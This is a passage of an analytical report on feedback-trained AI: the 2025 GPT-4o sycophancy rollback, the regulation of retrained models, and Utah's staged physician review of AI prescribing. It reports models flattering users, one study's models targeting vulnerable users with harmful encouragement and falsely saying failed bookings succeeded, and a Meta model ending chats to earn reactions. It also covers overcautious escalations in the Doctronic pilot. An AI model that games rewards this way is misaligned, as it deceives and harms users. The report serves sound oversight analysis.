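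For example, the training data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants improve enough for the model to accept them all, although only three are qualified. The college adds all four to the data as "qualified", plus two people labelled by staff, one qualified and one not. The share of "qualified" labels rises from 50% to 70%, so the next model will accept applicants more readily.

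Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every year. If human labels are too small a share of the new data, the model eventually accepts everyone. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, because people have less reason to improve when the model accepts more of them. In simulations with 2,000 model labels for every 100 human ones, acceptance rates rose and the share of truly qualified applicants fell after the first round.

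The college could not see this from its own records, because the model's labels would agree with its decisions. Staff could find the difference only by looking at the human labels separately.

Xie and Zhang propose labelling applicants at random according to the model's estimated probabilities. An applicant to whom the model gives a 60% chance of being qualified would get the label "qualified" 60% of the time, not every time. This stabilises the acceptance rate but preserves any bias in the human labels, so a group that staff underrate stays at a disadvantage. The proofs assume that the true link between applicants' features and their qualifications never changes, so they don't cover concept drift.

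### Rules on changing an approved model

Regulators approve a particular version of a system, so automatic retraining raises the question of when a changed model needs a new approval. In the United States, makers of medical devices can get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain:

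- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The agency issued the first version of this guidance in December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that some changes still require a new application.

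A policy like DARE should be fairly easy to describe in such a plan, because it has two possible actions and one fixed way of fine-tuning. H-LLM would be much harder to include, because it generates repairs after a fault appears. A manufacturer could limit it to a list of approved repairs, or use it only to diagnose faults and leave the repairs to people.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. The text published in 2024 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

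It is still unclear how this will work in practice. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed some of the Act's deadlines (COBALT summarises the changes). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

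The rules also affect who is responsible for a repair. An organisation that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The new provider then has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and ensure that the system passes a conformity assessment. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model and lets a learned policy retrain it could take on these duties if a retraining goes beyond what the original provider planned.

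## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: reinforcement learning from user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when they needed correction. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

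OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. They give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users in stages. |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they conclude that the model is misbehaving. |
| 27 April, late | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
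| 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or a test that separates the effects of the changes.

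A new reward can weaken the influence of an old one without altering it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users would give a thumbs-up to 50% of frank answers and 90% of flattering ones. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs-up rate, the frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. At a w of 0.3, the frank answer totals 0.95 and the flattering one 0.87. At 0.6, the totals are 1.10 and 1.14, so training favours flattery.

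Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far such a difference can shift a model. In idealised training, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × exp(βr)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the training. Take a model that endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and suppose every endorsement earns one point more than a correction. With a β of 1 the rate rises to 40%, and with a β of 2 to 65%. A model that almost never endorses the belief changes little, from 0.1% to 0.3% with a β of 1.

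To measure how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's mistake, researchers collected questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting high-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

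Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that placing a matching user profile just before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### What a rating records

Rating a response is optional. OpenAI does not give the share of responses that users rate, but Meta has published figures for a similar signal, the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its chatbot. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages, often in emotional conversations or as a farewell.

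Users also rate advice before they know how it turned out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a person who was convinced by ChatGPT's flattery that a project would succeed and later regretted trusting it. If that person had given the answer a thumbs-up on the first day, it would have stayed in the data as a positive rating.

The person rating an answer is usually the person whose belief it supports or contradicts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

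*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to earn Love reactions. The researchers trained a second model to predict the reactions, added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
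|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. The most heavily trained version therefore learned to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye turn after turn. Safety scores fell in both trained versions.

### Better ratings, worse answers

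A hypothetical chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, 2,000 of them with people in a fragile state who want it to endorse a harmful plan. About 5% of these people leave a rating, compared with 1% of other users. An update then makes the chatbot more agreeable to everyone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up among 980 ratings from other users | 80% | 85% |
| Thumbs-up among 100 ratings from fragile users | 50% | 90% |
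| Thumbs-up among all 1,080 ratings | 77% | 85% |
| Harmful answers to fragile users, per day | 100 | 1,200 |

Splitting the ratings by group would not reveal the problem, because approval rises most among the people who get the worst answers. Reviewers who read 500 random conversations and judged the answers by the company's rules would find six harmful answers on average, compared with 0.5 before the update.

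A model can also learn to treat users differently depending on what they reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

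Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. In another setting, a model learned to tell users falsely that failed bookings had succeeded. When a second language model filtered such conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

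Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how common such behaviour would be with real people. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the April update targeted particular users, and the update's flattery was obvious to many users.

### Why the tests missed it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users.

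OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results were favourable, but they added little independent evidence. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a rise in thumbs-ups showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better. If flattery pleases users, it raises both the reward and the test result.

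Expert testers talked to the model and judged it against OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive measurements more weight than these impressions and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Vague unease is a weak reason to stop a release, since experts can dislike a change of style. But OpenAI could have measured the change by having reviewers mark unjustified agreement in 300 random responses from each version. A rise from 5% to 15% would have been far too large to attribute to chance, and at two minutes a response the review would have taken 20 hours.

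### Where outside reporting differs

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Its account differs from the company's on three points.

OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the testers' warning was more specific than OpenAI implies.

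According to four employees, people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI mentions patterns of use among its measures but does not explain how much return visits counted. It describes several interacting causes, whereas the reporters describe only one, which is that conversations users had liked were given too much weight.

The third difference concerns the rollback. OpenAI says it restored an earlier version with "more balanced responses". The reporters say this version dated from late March and was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. An automatic rollback would have had the same limitation, because it can only restore an existing version.

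Users exposed the April update's flattery by complaining publicly. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Such complaints come from people who recognise flattery, because those who believe it have little reason to object. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no alarms on individual conversations that might have identified such users.

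The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

### Promises and later system cards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
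- include sycophancy tests in its deployment process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if the company measured satisfaction well. Return visits, for example, can come from dependence as well as from good advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

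The first large change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On fixed test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

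The live figures come from a random sample of responses, so they include conversations that nobody rated. But if the same grader supplied the training reward, it could miss the same flattery it missed in training. Meta runs a similar risk when it uses AI both to remove posts and to measure prevalence. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that the improvement is real but warns that training against visible sycophancy may eventually make it subtler. In independent tests, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

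OpenAI then broadened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a new test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured undesired responses in sensitive conversations during A/B testing, which addresses the gap in testing that had allowed the April update to be released.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the default models released in August 2026, covers mental health and emotional reliance but gives no separate sycophancy score. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the main model's responses met OpenAI's rules, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. Live tests showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

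As in April 2025, the live results were favourable while another test indicated a possible problem. This time OpenAI measured the responses themselves, which is much better evidence than users' approval. But, as with the marketplace's random reviews, a live sample can easily miss an increase in a rare failure.

### The case for using ratings

Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. A user also knows what they meant to ask and may know whether suggested code ran. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

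Human preferences are also less sycophantic than the April episode might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with ties in the rest. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

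When Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer widened to 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected from recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was 2 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. The two datasets differed in their conversations and instructions as well as in who judged the answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of users judging answers for themselves.

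Some people also want a warmer chatbot. About 10% of the discussions in the study of user reactions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

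Ratings are therefore worth collecting, but a company needs another standard for judging whether an answer was good. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness. Another option is to let users flag cases for a separate judge to assess. OpenAI does this in one of its 2026 factual accuracy tests, which uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. A language model with web access checks the new answers. On these conversations, the main GPT-5.6 model's factual error rate was about 60% lower than its predecessor's.

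## AI prescribing in Utah: reducing physician review in stages

A physician's judgement is a more reliable label for a medical decision than a patient's thumbs-up, but it takes up a physician's time. In Utah, two companies are testing how much physician review an AI prescriber needs. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's issues new ones for acne. In both pilots, physicians approve every prescription at first, then review each one after the AI has issued it, and finally check only a sample. MLDemon uses the results of earlier labels to determine when to request more, whereas these pilots reduce review after planned numbers of cases, if the state agrees.

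### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service began in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A renewal costs $4 and involves four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
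2. Software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its original list had about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

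### Two versions of the first 250 cases

The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
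| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) and Becker's reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total, but the state later changed this condition, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

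The sources also differ on phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but under the agreement, physicians still review every case in phase 2, and sampling begins only in phase 3.

Counting by group matters most for drugs that few patients request. Suppose 4% of requests are for blood thinners. The first 250 patients would include about ten requesting them, and a system that made a serious error in 26% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of making none in those ten. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase 2.

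### What a clean record can prove

If a system makes a serious error in 1.2% of cases, there is still a 5% chance that physicians will find none in 250 cases. The table gives the error rate that would leave the same 5% chance for other numbers of cases. Its last column shows how many serious errors each rate would produce in 20,000 renewals, a plausible volume given that Doctronic's founders told Fortune tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

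| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 20,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

In Phase 3, physicians would find common problems quickly but rare ones slowly. If the AI makes a certain error once in 1,000 renewals and physicians check a random 10%, they would see the error about once in 10,000 renewals. By then, the AI will have made it ten times on average. At 20,000 renewals a year, the error would affect about 20 patients, and physicians would see about two of the cases. If they checked only 5%, which the agreement also allows, they would see one case on average and have a 37% chance of seeing none all year.

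Physicians could find more serious errors with the same effort by checking a larger share of the riskier renewals. They could then weight the results by each case's chance of selection, as in the tax audits.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly:

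| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

Per 100 cases, physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the 72 recommended renewals and called 31% of the 28 escalations overly cautious. Without the total number of cases, it is hard to tell how precise these figures are. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the 95% interval around 91% would run from about 84% to 95%, and with 1,000, from about 89% to 93%.

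Doctronic's physicians also gave a second opinion when the first reviewer wanted more information. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate. But nobody gave a second opinion on cases the first physician had approved, so this procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The agreement rate depends on whose approval a renewal needs. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second approved six of those nine. Agreement is therefore 91% if only the first physician's approval counts, and 97% if approval from either physician is enough. If both must approve, agreement falls to roughly 85%, assuming the two physicians are interchangeable, because the second would then also have questioned about six of the 91 renewals that the first approved.

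On the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other in 88% of cases. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, which reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect ordinary differences of opinion between physicians. But two physicians can agree on a wrong decision, especially if both lack the same information.

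Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state's office considers overcaution appropriate for a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. To avoid the nine overly cautious escalations, the company would have to loosen rules that also produced 19 justified ones. The looser system would approve kinds of cases that the current one has never approved, so the current system's agreement rate would not apply to them. The state would need to decide whether the change requires a new review, a question that also arises when an approved medical device is retrained.

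Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, any continuation needs a separate decision, but the FAQ does not mention a renewal or a move to phase 2.

### Less careful reviewers can produce higher agreement

A physician who sees that the AI has approved a renewal may look less carefully for reasons to refuse it, just as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists in the mammogram study. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of renewals and nearly a third of escalations, so they did not simply accept everything, but those figures do not measure how many unsafe renewals they missed.

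The usual remedy is blind review, in which physicians record their own decision before they see the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 20 of them unsafe, and physicians are more careful when they decide first:

| | Physician sees the AI's decision | Physician decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe renewals caught, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Safe renewals questioned, out of 980 | 20 | 49 |
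| Agreement with the AI | 97.0% | 93.5% |

If the state required 95% agreement, the system would pass only with the worse reviewers. Blind review would therefore make the agreement rate more informative, and physicians could use it for only a random subset of cases to save time.

Another way to test reviewers is to mix in fictitious patients whose renewals contain known errors. If physicians catch only 10 of 20 such errors, they would find the rare error in the earlier example about once in 20,000 renewals rather than once in 10,000.

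The EU's AI Act does not govern care in Utah, but its Article 14 addresses the same weakness. As published in 2024, the article requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, and disregard or reverse it. It does not require blind review. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

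### Information that the physician never receives

Doctronic's reviewers judge each case from information that the AI collected, so hiding the AI's decision from them would not make them fully independent. If the AI fails to discover that a patient is pregnant, even a careful physician may approve the same unsuitable drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the gaps in Surescripts, which lists the drugs a pharmacy dispensed but does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital discharge notes. The office pointed out that emergency departments, online clinics and pharmacists also renew prescriptions without complete records. But it accepted that an emergency physician can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know them, and that missing history matters most in long-term illness, which is what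 the pilot covers.

The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their health records or book a free video appointment, but should not require either. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude many of the people the service could help most. The memo also argues that full records would add little safety because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker because the memo also links laboratory results to the safe use of metformin and statins, both of which are on the list.

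For some drugs, the office wanted extra checks. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, neurological symptoms that could mean bleeding in the brain, newly started medicines that interact with the drug, and recent or planned invasive procedures. If the patient answered yes to any, the AI would have to escalate the case. Patients would also need to see a physician after about 90 days, with up-to-date laboratory results.

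Harm after a renewal may also go unnoticed. Doctronic must report any harm it learns about, but it does not alert the patient's usual doctor to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It sends the renewal to Surescripts, where other doctors can look it up, but a doctor who treats a side effect months later may still not connect it with the AI. Contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals would provide evidence that a review of the AI's records cannot.

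### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla's one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults scan their faces from five angles and answer questions about their health. The AI rates the acne and can choose among eight creams and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The AI cannot prescribe pills, and it must refuse or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

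ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

1. Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. A physician then reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

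ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state's FAQ supports the company's version, which has weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%.

Having two physicians in the first stage makes it more likely that at least one notices an error. If each catches half of the unsafe prescriptions and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If both see the same AI recommendation and it leads them to make the same mistakes, together they catch only 50%.

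Nolla's plan has numerical targets, unlike the Doctronic agreement. To advance to the next stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It must also have applied every rule that should block a prescription. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

A target of 95% is hard to test on 100 cases. A system whose true agreement rate is 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching the target, while one whose true rate is exactly 95% has a 38% chance of missing it. The target also gives every disagreement equal weight, although a disagreement over two similar creams matters less than mistaking another disease for acne.

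A short first stage is easier to defend because the drugs are low-risk. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But even a poor choice of cream would seldom cause a serious adverse event, so the absence of such events in a few hundred patients is weak evidence that the AI chooses well.

### When to move forward or back

Doctronic's agreement lists three measures for judging phase 1: the share of requests that the AI approves, how closely its decisions match those of physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. It sets no pass marks for them. Only the comparison with physicians bears directly on safety, and a higher approval rate could even mean that the AI is screening requests less carefully.

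It would be better to base the move to each new stage on how many serious errors could have gone unnoticed. For example, the state could require 3,000 consecutive cases without a serious error if it wanted to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Reaching that number might take years for a small group of drugs. The state could then keep full review for that group, or accept a higher limit and disclose the risk.

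The agreement also doesn't specify any event that would automatically return Doctronic to full review, although the state can change or end the pilot at any time. In Nolla's pilot, after a severe adverse event or critical system failure, the company must notify regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must again review every prescription.

That rule depends on somebody reporting harm. A second trigger could use the monthly sample. Suppose a system issues 2,000 renewals a month, physicians check a random 200, and the state accepts a serious-error rate of 0.1%.

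| Rule for returning to full review | Chance of a return in a month if the error rate is 0.1% | Chance if the rate has risen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One serious error in the sample | 18% | 87% |
| Two serious errors in the sample | 1.7% | 60% |

The first rule would often send an acceptable system back, while the second would more often leave a dangerous one running for another month. A compromise would be to check several hundred more cases after the first error and restore full review if physicians find another.

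### The licensing board's objections

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

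State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had examined the proposal before the launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. It also cites the company's monthly reports and the state's power to cancel the pilot. These safeguards are a good reason not to stop phase 1, but the board's point about clinical judgement applies mainly to the later phases, in which nobody reviews a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

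Other groups raised similar concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

The objections led to some changes. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches. It also set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its pilot received approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews.

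### Misuse, liability and wider use

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it analysed as minor to moderate at most. An outside red team, which tried to make the system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed rules blocked controlled substances.

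Few ordinary patients would have tried to deceive the system, so a clean record with them is consistent with the red team's findings. Random samples would contain few such attempts for the same reason. The state therefore needs to repeat the adversarial tests when the software changes, as well as review normal cases.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the state's office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The office's FAQ now states that companies cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves.

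Every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name, even if the AI made the decision. According to the FAQ, licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state will not enforce several conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but the physician is less professionally accountable than for an ordinary prescription.

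Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system raises the question of whether it is a medical device that needs FDA permission.

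Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions such as antibiotics in low-risk cases. Agreement on renewals would be poor evidence that the AI can handle new prescriptions, because it would have to make the diagnosis and choose the drug, which another clinician has already done for a renewal. The state has kept the two kinds of pilot separate and requires a new agreement for each product. When it presented to the licensing board, it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.
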